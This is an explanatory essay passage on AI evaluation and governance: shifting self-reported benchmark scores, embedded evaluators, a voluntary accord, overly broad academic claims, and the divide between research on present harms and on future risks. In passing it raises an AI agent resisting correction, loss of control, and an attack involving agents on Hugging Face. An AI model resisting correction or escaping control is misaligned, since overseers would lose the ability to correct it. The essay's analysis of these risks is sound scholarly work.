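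Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that people can project utopian or dystopian qualities onto AGI to support their demands for power and resources. A company's warnings about its own products therefore deserve as much scrutiny as its boasts, though they may still be true even if the company has a motive to exaggerate.

### Who can check the figures

Researchers at Michigan could design their own test of Epic's sepsis model because they had their patients' records. The developer of a general model usually chooses the tests, the settings and the models to compare it with, and other people see only the results.

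The launch of Astra shows how unstable self-measured figures can be. The Next Web, citing an investigation by Fortune, reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A rival model's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some changes favoured OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers complained that the model's documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

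Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score, which would be an easy improvement. A score that is still changing on launch day is also a problem for a seller who must have evidence for a claim when making it.

One alternative is embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see failed training runs and internal records that a customer never sees. However, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of Sol, whereas hospital researchers do not need Epic's permission to describe what happened to their own patients.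 Embedded evaluators will be a much weaker check if they work under terms similar to METR's.

Later that month at the White House, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and external auditors. It has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Auditors can also confirm that a company followed its own procedures without finding out whether its benchmark figures are right. The closest an ordinary buyer can come to the Michigan study is still to test the general model on their own work and publish the result.

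### Conclusions wider than the systems studied

Academic researchers make overly broad claims about AI too. Rystrøm and colleagues sort AI systems into five types according to what they mean for public values such as accountability:

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | State software for deciding who qualifies for benefits |
| Glass-box | Learns rules that experts can inspect | A regression that scores families for risk of child abuse |
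| Black-box | Learns rules that even experts can't meaningfully inspect | A deep neural network trained to recognise faces |
| General-purpose | Adapts a broadly trained model to many tasks | The MyCity chatbot |
| Agentic | Pursues goals over many steps and acts on its surroundings | A language model that can use other software |

They then examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 55% of the papers, they could not tell which type of system the researchers had studied. In 31%, the researchers justified the work by citing one type of system but studied another, and 41% of the papers drew at least one conclusion broader than the evidence supported. None of the papers studied an agentic system.

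These distinctions affect the advice a government gets. A study of a risk score might conclude that an agency needs plenty of its own data to use AI, but the agency doesn't need much to use a chatbot it buys ready-made. A finding that officials can review each of a chatbot's answers doesn't apply to an AI agent that takes 50 actions between reviews.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain. One doubtful claim counted against a whole paper, which raises the rates. The second reviewer removed 20 of 148 criticisms but could not add any, which lowers the rates. The sample also covers a single field. Even so, the same mistake is easy to make when comparing narrow and general systems, for example by treating the care-management algorithm as evidence that an agent would resist correction.

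### Present harms and future risks

Researchers who study present harms and those who study future risks have often worked separately. The first group starts from documented cases, such as biased risk scores, and asks who suffered and who was responsible. These researchers often suspect that talk of extinction distracts from injuries that companies are causing now. The second group starts from arguments about what a more capable system might do, and looks for ways to prevent it before there are any victims. They often think that today's failures, however serious, are small compared with what could follow.

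The dispute is also about values. Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind the pursuit of AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and they aim this criticism partly at people who say they are trying to make AGI safe. Whether or not the history is accurate, criticizing people's motives in this way makes it hard to collaborate with them.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that the division between near- and long-term concerns was a mistake and that each group's work bears on the other's. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in 2020, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointing out that the labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be.

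The Hugging Face attack shows why it helps to separate the questions. The agents already existed, the harm was immediate, and investigators had detailed records of it, which would make it a present harm. Yet the investigators came from organisations that mainly study future risks, and they cared about the attack largely because of what stronger agents might do. A cost-based health score is also hard to classify, because it is simple and well understood but could affect patients for decades if hospitals keep using it.

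*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an interim report chaired by Bengio (2024), was a larger attempt to bring the groups together. Its 75 experts classed product failures, bias and loss of control together as risks from malfunctions. Deborah Raji, who led the study of AI products that do not work, was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. The experts did not resolve their disagreements, and acknowledged that researchers still dispute how likely a loss of control is. They also limited the report to general-purpose AI, which left out most of the narrow products whose harms the first group had documented.
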